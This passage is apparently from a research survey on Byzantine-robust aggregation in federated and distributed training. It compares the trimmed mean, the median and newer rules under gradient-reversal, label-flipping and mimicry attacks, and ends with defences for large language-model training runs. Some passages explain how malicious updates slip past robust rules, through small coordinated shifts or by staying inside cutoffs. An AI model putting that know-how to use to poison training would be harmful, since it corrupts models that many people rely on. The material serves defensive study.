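| Small shifts | 89.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 92.1% |
| Mimicry | 91.9% | 91.3% | 95.7% | 92.6% |

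The new rule beat the trimmed mean and the median under every attack. Its lead was large under attacks that reverse gradients, but less than three points under small shifts and mimicry. The older rules held up better against gradient reversal when only half of the data was sorted, with the trimmed mean at 75% to 83% and the median at 87% to 91%.

On CIFAR-10, with four of 25 workers Byzantine and 40% of the data sorted, the lowest accuracy across the six attacks was 46.8% for the trimmed mean, 51.2% for the median and 68.2% for the new rule. When the researchers set f too high, at close to half the workers, the truncated-quadratic rule's performance changed little, but the trimmed mean did poorly under some attacks.

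These comparisons favour a rule that discards outliers, because Wang and colleagues deliberately enlarged the reversed mean to make it an outlier. With six attackers out of 20, each attacker sent −7 times the honest mean. They did not test an attacker who estimates the cutoff and stays just inside it. The Huber rule did better than the new one under small shifts and mimicry, the attacks that stay close to the honest updates.

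### Fast filters and learned weights

RandEigen, the near-linear-time filter described earlier, helps when a model has many parameters, but it does not remove the problem of divided data. If the workers fall into two groups with different data, the honest updates spread widely along the line between the groups, and the filter can miss malicious updates placed along that line.

Most rules give equal weight to every update they keep. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can leave some classes under-represented after the server removes suspicious workers. Its method, FedLAW, learns a weight for each worker during training. The weights must sum to 1, no weight may exceed a set limit, and only a set number of workers may have a weight above zero.

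Each training step takes two exchanges. The workers first send gradients, which the server combines using the workers' current weights to make a trial model. Each worker then reports its loss and gradient at the trial model. The server raises the weights of workers whose original gradients agree with the combined gradient at the trial model, and lowers the weights of those with high losses. It sets the smallest weights to zero and makes the real step with the new weights.

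This gives the server information that the median and trimmed mean don't use, but the workers supply it, and a Byzantine worker can report a false loss. Parsa and colleagues prove a separate guarantee for that case. Their main guarantee assumes that no Byzantine update has a larger norm than the largest honest update, a condition the server can approximately enforce by clipping.

The main guarantee is also weak for large numbers of workers, because its error bound grows with the square root of the number of Byzantine workers, even when their fraction stays the same. With 80 Byzantine workers out of 200, the largest number in the paper's tests, the bound is at least 32 times the paper's measure of how far honest gradients differ in direction, which is too loose to predict much about accuracy.

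The tests compared FedLAW with rules including the trimmed mean, the median and centred clipping, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 200 workers, 10% to 40% of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, when 40% of workers flipped labels and the workers' data differed moderately, FedLAW reached 70.5%. Bulyan, the best of the other rules, reached 62.2%, so FedLAW led the trimmed mean and the median by at least eight points. When the same share of workers reversed their gradients and the data differed more, FedLAW led the best alternative by 3.1 points, and on MNIST under a similar attack it led by 3.6. Under small shifts on CIFAR-10, FedLAW only matched the strongest alternatives.

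With 200 workers and five runs per setting, this test is larger than most in the field. It did not include nearest-neighbour mixing, which had given the median and trimmed mean their largest gains. The attacks were label flipping, reversed gradients, a backdoor, a combined attack and small shifts. The test also left out workers who report false losses to gain weight, which is the most direct way to exploit the method.

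## What robust rules cost when workers are honest or weakly hostile

A robust rule has drawbacks in every round, whether or not any worker misbehaves. It makes the server's aggregate noisier, even when all workers draw from the same distribution. When their data differ, the rule also discards useful information, mostly from the workers with the most unusual data.

### Extra workers to offset the noise

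If n honest workers each send the true gradient of one parameter plus independent normal noise with variance σ², their mean has variance σ²/n. With many workers, the median's variance is πσ²/(2n), or 1.57 times as large. The trimmed mean drops a fraction β of the values from each end. With many workers, its variance is V/(n(1 − 2β)²), where V is the variance of the workers' values after every value beyond the two cut-offs is moved to the nearer cut-off. With β = 0.1, V is 0.679σ², so the trimmed mean's variance is 0.679/0.64, or 1.06, times the mean's.

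| Rule | Variance relative to the mean, normal noise | Workers needed to match an average of 100 | Variance relative to the mean, double-exponential noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 1.06 | 106 | 0.75 |
| Trimmed mean, 20% from each end | 1.14 | 114 | 0.65 |
| Median | 1.57 | 157 | 0.50 |

Variance is proportional to 1/n, so matching the mean's variance requires increasing the number of workers by the same factors. Trimming 10% from each end discards a fifth of the values but requires only 6% more workers, because the order of the discarded values still determines which ones remain. If no more workers are available, each worker could use larger batches instead, 57% larger for the median.

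The last column shows how much the number of workers needed depends on the noise. With double-exponential noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than normal noise, the median needs only half as many workers as the mean. Gradients averaged over large batches have nearly normal noise, so the figures for normal noise are a better guide for them.

### Guarding against too few or too many attackers

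The trimmed mean requires choosing b, the number of values to drop from each end, without knowing f, the true number of Byzantine workers. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyses the effects of setting b below f and above f when workers take several local steps per round.

If b is less than f, the guarantee no longer holds. The paper proves that training with some rules, including the trimmed mean, can then diverge even on simple problems, with a loss that grows without limit.

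If b is at least f, the error stays bounded but grows with b. Any rule that guards against b Byzantine workers has a robustness coefficient of at least

κ = b/(n − f − b)

when f are present. Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, had already analysed the case without Byzantine workers, in which the limit is b/(n − b).

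A robust rule can introduce error even when every worker is honest. Suppose all 16 workers are honest, and 12 send 0 while four send 1. A rule that guards against four attackers has to return 0, because the 12 might be the only honest workers. The true mean is 0.25, so the squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance. The formula gives the same ratio, 4/12.

Chen and colleagues prove that Krum after nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a factor of 84 of the limit. The trimmed mean reaches the limit exactly, as the earlier calculation with k out of m numbers shows when k is n − f − b.

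The error carries over to the trained model. For any rule that guards against b attackers, there are problems on which the squared norm of the honest gradient stays at or above κG², no matter how long training lasts. Overestimating f should therefore matter little when workers have similar data and much more when their data differ.

Chen and colleagues tested this by training a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers and the trimmed mean. In some runs, four workers were Byzantine and sent random noise.

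| Values dropped at each end (b) | No attack, similar data | No attack, very different data | Four Byzantine, similar data | Four Byzantine, very different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 80.2% | 65.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 79.5% | 62.3% | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 51.9% | 25.7% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 48.5% | 75.8% | 54.6% |
| 7 (median) | 77.9% | 43.4% | 74.0% | 43.7% |

With no attackers, using the median lowered accuracy by about two points when workers had similar data and by 22 points when their data was very different. Dropping four values from each end lowered it by 17 points in the second case. When four workers were Byzantine, dropping only three values from each end left accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

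With very different data across workers and b = 4, the network did better with four Byzantine workers than with none, probably because random noise mostly lands at the extremes. For each parameter, the server drops eight of the 16 values. When four of those are noise, it keeps eight of 12 honest values instead of eight of 16. The server would not gain this advantage if the attacker's values stayed within the honest range.

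When the server is unsure of f, the best choice of b depends on how similar the workers' data are. A generous b protects against complete failure, and it sacrifices little accuracy when the data are similar. When the data are very different, each extra value dropped can lower accuracy by several points, so getting better information about f is worth the effort.

### Rare data and wrong labels

When workers' data differ, the server may drop the same workers' values in every round. In the example with 12 zeros and four ones, the four workers that sent ones lose all their influence.

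A server that tries to protect workers with rare data may also protect bad workers. *FedPCA* (2025) found that workers with rare data and workers with wrong labels both have higher losses than typical workers. Training methods designed for fairness give more weight to workers with high losses, which helps those with rare data but also increases the influence of wrong labels. Adding a robust method reduces the weight of both groups.

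*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this conflict in q-fair learning, where each worker multiplies its update by its loss raised to a power q. Workers for whom the model performs worst therefore send longer updates. The server cannot use length alone to distinguish these updates from ones an attacker has enlarged.

FUSE uses a small trusted dataset, with 20 labelled examples per class, to calculate the direction each class should move the model. It then checks whether a worker's update could be a mixture of those directions. An honest worker with only rare classes passes this check, and FUSE rejected at most 9.7% of the updates from high-loss honest workers. The tests used ten honest workers and four attackers per round. On a news-classification task, the lowest accuracy across seven attacks was 77.8% for FUSE and 30.9% for the trimmed mean. These gains depend on clean data that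 many servers do not have, and on the assumption that each class looks similar on every worker.

### Hospitals of unequal size

Robust rules can also reduce the influence of large workers. In the skin-image data that Malkani studied, the largest centre lost influence, while the coordinate-wise and geometric medians gave the smallest one 1.6 to 1.7 times an equal share. With the geometric median, accuracy on the smallest centre's own images rose from 76.6% to 91.3%. But accuracy for the worst-served centre fell from 43.8% with averaging to 39.5% with the trimmed mean and 37.1% with the coordinate-wise median.

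Those figures come from weighting every hospital equally, which itself lowers accuracy. For skin images, weighting hospitals by the amount of data they hold, as FedAvg does, raised the accuracy of averaging from 49.6% to 54.8%. The trimmed mean is therefore 8.3 points less accurate than FedAvg, and the median 10.5 points less, even though every hospital is honest.

Restoring the weights can make matters worse. A weighted median sorts the values and adds up their weights from the bottom until they reach half of the total. The largest skin-image centre held 53.4% of the training data, so the weighted median always equalled that centre's value for every parameter, and the other five centres had no influence. When Malkani removed one of the five from training, accuracy on that centre's patients fell by at most 0.7 points, so it had gained almost nothing by taking part.

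It is safer to trim by count first and then apply the weights only to the values that remain. Malkani compared the options under attack by making each hospital the attacker in turn. A control run left that hospital out but gave the others the same batches of data, to separate the damage done by the attack from the loss of the hospital's honest data. The whole study comprised 54,214 training runs.

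The table shows the results when the largest skin-image centre attacked, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Rule | Lost because the centre's data were missing | Lost through the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, equal weights | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Averaging, weighted by data | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| Trimmed mean, equal weights | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| Trimmed mean, weighted after trimming | 12.1 | 3.0 |
| Median, equal weights | 7.5 | 3.8 |
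| Median, weighted by data | 11.4 | 25.1 |

With equal weights, most of the drop under the median and the trimmed mean came from the missing data, which no aggregation rule can replace. Without the control, that part of the drop would have seemed to come from the rules. The weighted median did worse than any form of averaging because the attacker alone determined the result.

Among the four heart-disease hospitals, the robust rules barely improved accuracy. With one attacker, averaged over the attacks and the choice of hospital, accuracy was 64.3% with equally weighted averaging and 64.4% with the median or the trimmed mean. When the attacker shifted its values by only one standard deviation of the honest updates, the accuracy of the worst-served honest hospital fell by 0.3 points with averaging and 9.5 with the median. The benefit was clearer in the two collaborations with six members, where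 one attacker reduced performance by about nine points with averaging and 1.5 to 5.5 with the robust rules.

### When bad workers only mislabel their data

A worker whose only fault is wrong labels is much less dangerous to averaging than one that can send any vector. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, proved that averaging can then have the best possible order of error. The result rests on four premises:

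1. Bad workers change only the labels of their examples and otherwise run the normal training program.
2. Their gradients are never further than a distance A from the average honest gradient.
3. No honest worker's gradient is further than a distance ξ from that average.
4. A is at most of the same order as ξ.

Averaging's error follows from the first two premises, as it did for copied updates. If a fraction δ of the workers are mislabelled, the result is at most δA from the honest average, so the lasting part of the squared gradient is of order δ²A². Peng and colleagues prove that a method that does not know which workers are honest cannot guarantee a lower order than δ² times the smaller of A² and ξ². Under the fourth premise, averaging matches this limit for any δ.

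For the trimmed mean, the paper gives an error of order δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)². The denominator multiplies the error by 1.6 when δ is 0.1 and by 25 when δ is 0.4. For centred clipping, the error is of order δξ². Both are upper bounds that omit constants, so they do not prove that the trimmed mean is worse when few workers are bad.

The limit of order δ²ξ² agrees with the earlier floor of order δG². G² bounds the mean squared distance, while ξ bounds the largest distance. In the hardest problems, only about a fraction δ of the honest workers are at distance ξ, so G² is about δξ² and the earlier floor is also of order δ²ξ².

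### Why wrong labels do limited harm

The second premise holds for softmax regression, the standard linear classifier. Suppose an example has a feature vector a, such as its pixel values, and the model gives class k probability pₖ. Class k's part of the gradient is (pₖ − 1)a if the label is k and pₖa otherwise. Changing the label adds the vector a to one class's part and subtracts it from another's, so the gradient moves by at most √2 times the length of a, and no choice of labels can make the update arbitrarily large.

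The fourth premise requires data that differ greatly between workers. If each honest worker holds a single class, honest gradients differ by amounts similar to those that wrong labels cause. The proof's bound is loose, allowing A to be about eight times ξ with ten classes and nine honest workers, even if all workers' features are of similar size. But in the experiments, the measured values of A and ξ were close.

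The trimmed mean can do more harm than a worker with mislabelled data, as the biases in a classifier's last layer show. Suppose ten workers each hold one digit, and the worker with the nines labels them as zeros. At the start of training, the network gives every digit a probability of 1/10. For each digit from 1 to 8, the worker holding that digit sends a bias gradient of −9/10 and the other nine send +1/10. Averaging gives 0, so those biases do not change. The trimmed mean with b = 1 drops the −9/10 and returns +1/10, which lowers the probability of all eight digits.

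Most of averaging's error is on the digit 0, where two workers send −9/10 and the result is −0.1 instead of the honest average of −0.01. Summed over all ten biases, the trimmed mean's squared error is about 11 times that of averaging.

### Label-flipping experiments and the 2018 results

Peng and colleagues trained models with nine honest workers and one that replaced each label y with 9 − y, or with the least likely label under the current model. All workers used momentum. They compared averaging, the trimmed mean, centred clipping and two rules that discard suspicious updates, but not the median.

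When each worker held data from only one class, averaging did best under attack on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, although it did worse than it did without an attack. The trimmed mean failed on the neural networks. When the workers' data differed moderately, the results were mixed, and the trimmed mean was again the worst on CIFAR-10.

A further test on MNIST varied how the digits were divided among workers and the share of labels that the bad worker flipped. Averaging performed best at every share in only the most extreme of the six divisions. In the next most extreme, it performed best unless the worker flipped every label. The case for averaging is therefore strongest when workers have almost no classes in common.

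That restriction explains the apparent conflict with Yin and colleagues, who found in 2018 tests that label flipping hurt averaging more than the median or the trimmed mean. Because they divided the images at random, the honest gradients nearly agreed and ξ was small, while the wrong labels still produced a large A, so the fourth premise fails. Averaging still makes an error of order δA, but a robust rule can discard the flipped gradients as outliers and lose little useful information.

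The 2024 experiments show the same reversal for softmax regression, where averaging was visibly less accurate than the other rules on shuffled data. The 2018 and 2024 results for neural networks are harder to reconcile. In 2018, one mislabelled worker in ten lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 17 points with averaging, but in 2024, networks trained with averaging on shuffled data stayed close to the result without an attack. Shorter training in 2018 may partly explain the difference. Averaging gradients from mislabelled workers is equivalent to training on pooled data with some wrong labels, and a flexible network can eventually learn the correct label for an image if most similar images have it.

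Methods other than averaging can also work when workers' data differ greatly. Two that Peng and colleagues didn't test, the geometric median and the trimmed mean with mixing, both reached about 94% accuracy in the experiments of Allouah and colleagues with four label-flipping workers out of 17.

The advantage of averaging can be greater in networks without a server, where each worker combines its model with those of its neighbours. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, point out that the share of bad workers in one neighbourhood can be much higher than the overall share. Even if only one worker in ten is bad, a third of the models that an honest worker with two neighbours combines may come from mislabelled data. The error of a robust rule depends on that local share, while the error of averaging with suitable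 weights depends only on the overall share. Averaging can therefore have a smaller error when the bad workers are concentrated around a few honest ones, or when the links between honest workers are sparse or broken.

*Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms* (2025) proves that, under robust rules, arbitrary messages can harm a model's performance on new data more than poisoned data can. A guarantee designed for arbitrary messages may therefore be too pessimistic for mislabelled data.

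This reason for choosing averaging depends on the first premise. A faulty labelling process in a hospital would satisfy it, but a worker with altered software might not, because it can send anything. The proof also assumes that every worker has the same amount of data. FedAvg weights workers by how much data they have, so there δ has to be the bad workers' share of the total weight.

### How many attackers are realistic

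In most of the experiments described so far, between 5% and almost 50% of the workers were Byzantine. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that such percentages are unrealistic for systems that train on phones. Google's keyboard app had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. The attacker would have to buy and modify devices at about $25 each, or rent or build a large network of hacked phones, and then keep the attack software compatible with an app that changes often. According to the paper, an attacker could practically poison the data of at most 0.1% of workers and control the updates of at most 0.01%.

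At those levels, plain averaging still trained useful models. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of workers had poisoned data, and to 82.9% when attackers controlled the updates of 0.01% of workers. On a dataset of shopping records, accuracy fell by nine points when attackers controlled 0.01% of workers. With robust rules, accuracy fell by at most about one point. Limiting the length of each update protected the model about as well as the trimmed mean, with almost no extra computation. Limiting how much data each worker could contribute also defended effectively against poisoned data.

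The scoring favours averaging because Shejwalkar and colleagues report the highest accuracy reached in any round. One huge update can ruin an averaged model, but the score still reflects the best model from before the damage. In most rounds, the server's random sample of workers contained no attacker.

The paper also measured accuracy without an attack, using 1,000 workers with different data. Averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6%, the median 84.2% and Krum 46.9%. The tie is weak evidence that trimming doesn't reduce accuracy, because the paper trims as many values from each end as there are attackers in the round, so here it apparently trimmed none.

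Attackers may not always be so rare. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service can keep out fake accounts, which are far cheaper than compromised devices. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) estimates that in a system with about 3,400 workers, making 5% of them malicious costs $179 with fake accounts and $17,000 with compromised devices. Fake accounts do less damage at the same share. With a limit on update length, they reduced accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 3.0 for compromised devices. But an attacker can afford to create more of them. Raising their share to 30% cost $1,458 and reduced accuracy by 17 points.

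Shejwalkar and colleagues consider deliberate attacks unlikely to be a major risk in small collaborations between institutions, because the members sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software. Neither precaution rules out a miscalibrated scanner or a label-conversion mistake, both of which Malkani lists as possible causes of corrupted updates. If one hospital in a collaboration of four has either problem, 25% of the workers are faulty.

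## Client sampling, secure aggregation and large models

Most results so far assume that every worker takes part in every round and sends a single gradient that the server can read. FedAvg on phones may meet none of these conditions, because the server samples only some workers in each round, workers take many local steps, and cryptography may hide their individual updates. Robust rules also require a lot of memory and communication for models with billions of parameters.

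### Local steps

A worker that takes several steps on its own data moves towards the model that best fits those data. Researchers call this client drift. Two honest workers might have the losses 3θ²/2 and (θ − 4)²/2, whose average is lowest at θ = 1. Starting there with a learning rate of 0.1, one local step changes their models by −0.3 and +0.3. These changes cancel, so the average model stays at θ = 1.

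After ten local steps, the changes are −0.97 and +1.95. The gap between the honest updates has grown from 0.6 to 2.9, which makes Byzantine updates harder to detect. The average of the honest updates is also no longer zero, and training settles at θ = 1.6 even without an attack. Dividing the learning rate by ten reduces the gap to 0.55 and moves the final model back to 1.07.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, analysed FedAvg with a robust rule in place of the average. If workers take H local steps with a learning rate proportional to 1/H, the lasting part of the squared honest gradient is of order

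κ(σ²/H + G²).

Drift adds a separate error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(2/3) over T rounds. More local steps therefore reduce the lasting error, because each update is roughly an average of H noisy gradients. Nineteen local steps reduce the noise variance as much as worker momentum with β = 0.9. This is useful on phones, which may take part too rarely to build up meaningful momentum. Neither method reduces G². The theorem multiplies κG² by 990, so it is a better guide to trends than to actual errors.

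The researchers tested 5 to 35 local steps with 150 workers, 15 or 30 of them Byzantine, on handwritten characters and CIFAR-10. Accuracy under the stronger attacks rose with the number of local steps.

Zuo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning With Adaptivity to Data Heterogeneity*, proved a guarantee for the geometric median with any number of local steps. They assume that honest gradients never exceed a fixed length, which is false for ordinary least-squares regression if θ can take any value. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, call that assumption debatable. Their method pulls every update towards a direction that the server calculates from a small trusted dataset.

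### Samples with too many Byzantine workers

Suppose 20 of 100 workers are Byzantine and the server draws ten at random in each round. It draws two Byzantine workers on average, but the number varies from round to round, so b = 2 can be too low for the trimmed mean in some rounds.

| Rule | Byzantine workers it tolerates | Rounds with more than that |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 90% |
| Trimmed mean, b = 2 | 2 | 32% |
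| Trimmed mean, b = 3 | 3 | 11% |
| Median | 4 | 2.5% |

The trimmed mean with b = 2 loses its guarantee in about one round in three, when a huge value can survive the trimming.

The median fails only when at least five of the ten are Byzantine, which happens about once in 39 rounds. That is still too often, because 100 rounds have a 92% chance of including at least one such round. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) points out that a single round with a Byzantine majority can destroy the training run.

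Sampling more workers solves the problem. Allouah and colleagues give a formula for a sample size that keeps Byzantine workers in the minority throughout training. For a Byzantine fraction of 20%, 500 rounds and a 99% chance of success, it gives 57 workers, however many there are in total. This is more than necessary, since exact counting gives 27 when there are 100 workers and about 40 when there are very many. In a test with 150 workers, 30 of them Byzantine, training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 workers.

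Sampling is much less dangerous when attackers are rare. If 0.1% of workers are Byzantine, which Shejwalkar and colleagues considered a practical limit for poisoned data, the formula gives a sample of seven workers.

Small samples also require more trimming. With 150 workers, 15 of them Byzantine, the formula gives a sample of 26, and the researchers set b to 11. The server then drops 22 of the 26 values for each parameter, although the sample contains fewer than three Byzantine workers on average. With all 150 workers and b = 15, the trimmed mean's κ would be 0.125. With the sample of 26, it is about 0.9 in a typical round and 2.75 in the worst round the rule tolerates.

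Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, avoid aggregating only a small sample by storing each worker's latest momentum on the server. In each round, the server updates the vectors of the sampled workers and applies the robust rule to all n stored vectors. Most of these vectors are honest even if most of the sampled workers are Byzantine.

The researchers tested their method on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and gave each worker a 10% chance of selection. With centred clipping as the aggregation rule, ordinary methods collapsed during the first pass over the data, while theirs kept training under all five attacks. Their method did poorly with some other rules. The theory covers far fewer attackers than the test included. With the researchers' example constants, it allows a Byzantine fraction of less than 0.2%.

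Storing a vector for every worker is practical for 25 workers but not for a large phone network. For a million phones training a model with a million parameters, the vectors would take up 4 terabytes. The server must also recognise each phone when it returns, which rules out anonymous uploads.

Another method clips the changes in workers' gradients between rounds, which limits the damage a Byzantine majority can do in one round. In Otsuka and colleagues' tests, a version of it was usually stable but less accurate than their own method, and it sometimes failed when workers held different data.

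### Secure aggregation

An update can reveal information about the data behind it. Secure aggregation hides individual updates and shows the server only their sum. In a common design, each pair of workers agrees on a random number, which one worker adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

For example, three workers might hold the values 1, 2 and 6. After adding and subtracting their random numbers, they send 31, −41 and 19. The random numbers cancel in the sum, which is 9, so the server can calculate the correct mean of 3. It cannot find the median, which is 2, because the order of the masked values does not reveal the order of the original ones. The sum does not determine the median either, since 3, 3 and 3 also add up to 9 but have a median of 3.

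Secure aggregation works with averaging but conflicts with any rule that has to sort or compare updates. *DSFL* (2025) notes that secure aggregation does not itself provide robustness. A Byzantine worker can still send a huge value, and the server can no longer see which worker sent it.

Clipping is the easiest defence to combine with secure aggregation, because the server still needs only a sum. Karimireddy and colleagues describe centred clipping as compatible with it. The server can publish the reference point and the radius τ, and each worker can clip the difference between its vector and the reference point before masking it. But a Byzantine worker can skip the clipping, so the system also needs a cryptographic proof that every masked difference is no longer than τ.

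Another option is to sum updates within small groups and let the server compare the group totals. *DSFL* combines group-based secure aggregation with a second server. Grouping has the same drawback as bucketing, since one Byzantine worker can control its group's total. Larger groups protect privacy better but tolerate fewer attackers. With 20 Byzantine workers among 100, about 36% of random groups of two contain at least one Byzantine worker. For groups of five, this rises to 68%, which is too many for a median of the group averages.

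*Giskard* (2026) finds the coordinate-wise median by counting. For each parameter, the system proposes a value p, and each worker sends 1 if its own value is at most p and 0 otherwise. The sum shows which side of p the median is on, and the system repeats the comparison with a new p from the remaining range. If each comparison halves the range, 20 comparisons narrow it by a factor of about a million.

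A check ensures that every hidden answer is 0 or 1, so each Byzantine worker can change a count by at most one. In the earlier seven-worker example, the result would stay between 0.9 and 1.1, as with the ordinary median, apart from the random noise that Giskard adds to protect privacy. However, each training round needs many exchanges instead of one.

The trimmed mean is harder to hide. *When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private?* (2026) calculates it from the overall average and the extreme values:

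TM(b) = (sum of all values − b largest − b smallest)/(n − 2b).

This reveals the extreme values, which are 40% of the values for every parameter when there are 100 workers and b = 20. Workers with unusual data are the most exposed. The formula also gives a wrong answer if a Byzantine worker includes a huge value in the sum but reports a different one among the extremes.

Workers can instead send visible updates with random noise added. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) combines clipping, noise and the trimmed mean, and warns that the noise spreads out the honest updates, which weakens protection against attackers. For example, if the honest updates have standard deviation σ, adding noise with standard deviation 2σ would make their spread about 2.2 times as large. Five colluders among 25 workers could then shift the median by 0.72σ instead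 of 0.32σ.

In that paper's tests, averaging and the trimmed mean both stayed close to their accuracy without an attack until about 20% of the workers were Byzantine. With 35% Byzantine workers, averaging reached only 32% accuracy. The trimmed mean's accuracy declined more slowly until the Byzantine fraction approached 30%, the share of values it trimmed from each end.

### Memory and communication at billions of parameters

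For a model with 8.6 billion parameters at four bytes each, a server that averages updates can keep a running total in 34 gigabytes. Computing the median or trimmed mean requires every worker's update, which takes 3.4 terabytes for 100 workers.

The server can avoid storing every worker's full update at once by processing a small block of parameters at a time. With 2-megabyte blocks, the values from 100 workers take up only 200 megabytes. But the server needs the same block from every worker before it can sort the values, so one slow connection can delay the result. A server that only averages can add blocks in whatever order they arrive.

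The amount of data machines send depends on how they combine their updates. In many data centres, each machine adds its values to a partial sum and passes it on. Medians cannot be combined this way, because the median of several groups' medians is generally not the overall median. If ten intermediate servers each handle ten workers, they can forward ten sums to the main server, but for an exact median they would have to forward all 100 updates.

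The machines can avoid this extra traffic by dividing the parameters among themselves. Each machine collects all the values for its share, calculates the median or trimmed mean and sends back the result. This moves about as much data as averaging with the parameters divided in the same way. But a hostile machine could falsify every result in its share, so the machines that calculate the results must be trustworthy.

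Compression causes a more basic problem for the median and trimmed mean. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model trained over the internet. Each participant sent only 64 of every 4,096 values in its update, rounded to two bits each, which cut the update from about 288 gigabytes to 2. The unsent values count as zero, so the median would be zero for every parameter that fewer than half of the participants had selected. A trimmed mean could also discard most of the nonzero values.

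### Two open training runs

Lidin and colleagues allowed anyone with at least eight high-end GPUs to join their training run. Participants took 30 local steps between exchanges. A validator program decided which updates to use. It tested some of them by measuring how much they lowered the loss on small batches of text. It also checked whether an update helped more on the participant's assigned text than on other text, which made it harder for participants to copy each other's work.

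The system then scaled the selected updates according to their median length and took a plain average. It therefore computed only one median, over the update lengths, instead of a median for every parameter. Scaling prevents a huge update from dominating the average, but it does not correct an update that points in the wrong direction.

Scoring updates is practical here because the organisers chose the training text and could test updates on it. It would be harder on phones, where the data are private and differ between owners. After training on about 1.1 trillion tokens (small pieces of text), the model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B. The score shows that open participation can produce a useful model, but not how many attackers the system could withstand.

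In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model for 40 days with 330 outside contributors. The system split the model into seven stages, and each worker held only one. Every 20 steps, workers with the same stage averaged 5% of its parameters, giving more weight to workers that had processed more samples.

Only the organisers' machines calculated these averages. An admission service checked the contributors' software, and workers shut themselves down if they detected invalid gradients or repeatedly missed the averaging. These checks matter because the weighted average itself offers no protection.

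The final model came close to one trained in a data centre, despite 669 arrivals and 607 departures. In smaller tests, training deteriorated only when participation in the averaging fell below about 85%. These results concern unreliable machines, which are a milder problem than hostile ones.

Both runs therefore averaged the updates or parameters and relied on other checks to keep bad workers out. Researchers do have access to code for robust rules. For example, Otsuka and colleagues extended public code with features from ByzFL, a framework for Byzantine-robust learning, to test the median, the geometric median, Krum and centred clipping.

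### Checks between pipeline stages

Splitting a model into stages across workers gives attackers another opportunity. During training, each stage sends intermediate results, called activations, to the next stage and receives gradients in return. A hostile worker can corrupt either, and the error passes through other workers before the averaging step, so a robust rule applied there is too late to stop it.

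*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps running averages of the activations and gradients and flags workers whose signals differ too much from these averages. The researchers tested this on a 600-million-parameter language model with 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82.

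| Attack | Loss without checks | Loss with checks | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced with zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 10.16 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Subtle noise in gradients | 4.18 | 3.94 | 79% |
| Gradients reversed | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0% |
| 10% of gradient signs flipped | 3.99 | 3.98 | 0% |

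The verifiers caught the most destructive attacks and missed some that did less harm. A small increase in loss might still matter over a run much longer than the 5,000 steps tested. In a larger test, with 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, the verifiers caught 69% of the attackers, and the loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

False alarms can also be a problem. When attackers sent old activations to a 1.2-billion-parameter model, only 37.5% of the workers the verifiers flagged were malicious. The method also needs about 1,000 initial steps with honest workers and an honest majority at every stage.

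Verifiers do not protect the averaging step, so a system may need a robust aggregation rule as well. The researchers replaced averaging with Krum or Bulyan while attackers corrupted the signals between stages. The loss was 3.87 with Krum and 3.88 with Bulyan, compared with 3.83 in a similar test with averaging. The two kinds of defence can therefore work together with only a small increase in loss, although this test did not measure how well they withstand attacks on both steps at once.

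### Robust Muon and watermarks

Malinovsky and colleagues combine the workers' momentum vectors with a robust rule before the Muon optimiser calculates its step. Muon limits the size of the step however large the combined vector is, so a round with too many Byzantine workers could still move the model in the wrong direction, but not arbitrarily far.

Besides the image tests described earlier, they trained a 38-million-parameter language model on short stories. Under attack, the Muon version predicted the text better than the SGD-based versions they tested. The model in Avraham and colleagues' run has more than 200 times as many parameters, so this result is weak evidence about training at that scale.

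Watermarking lets workers check later whether someone fine-tuned a language model on their data, but it does not protect training from Byzantine workers. Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026), in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, found that the RandEigen filter removed the signal of existing watermarks. Their own watermark survived because it changed each update only slightly but consistently over many rounds, which is also how small coordinated attacks get past robust aggregation rules.
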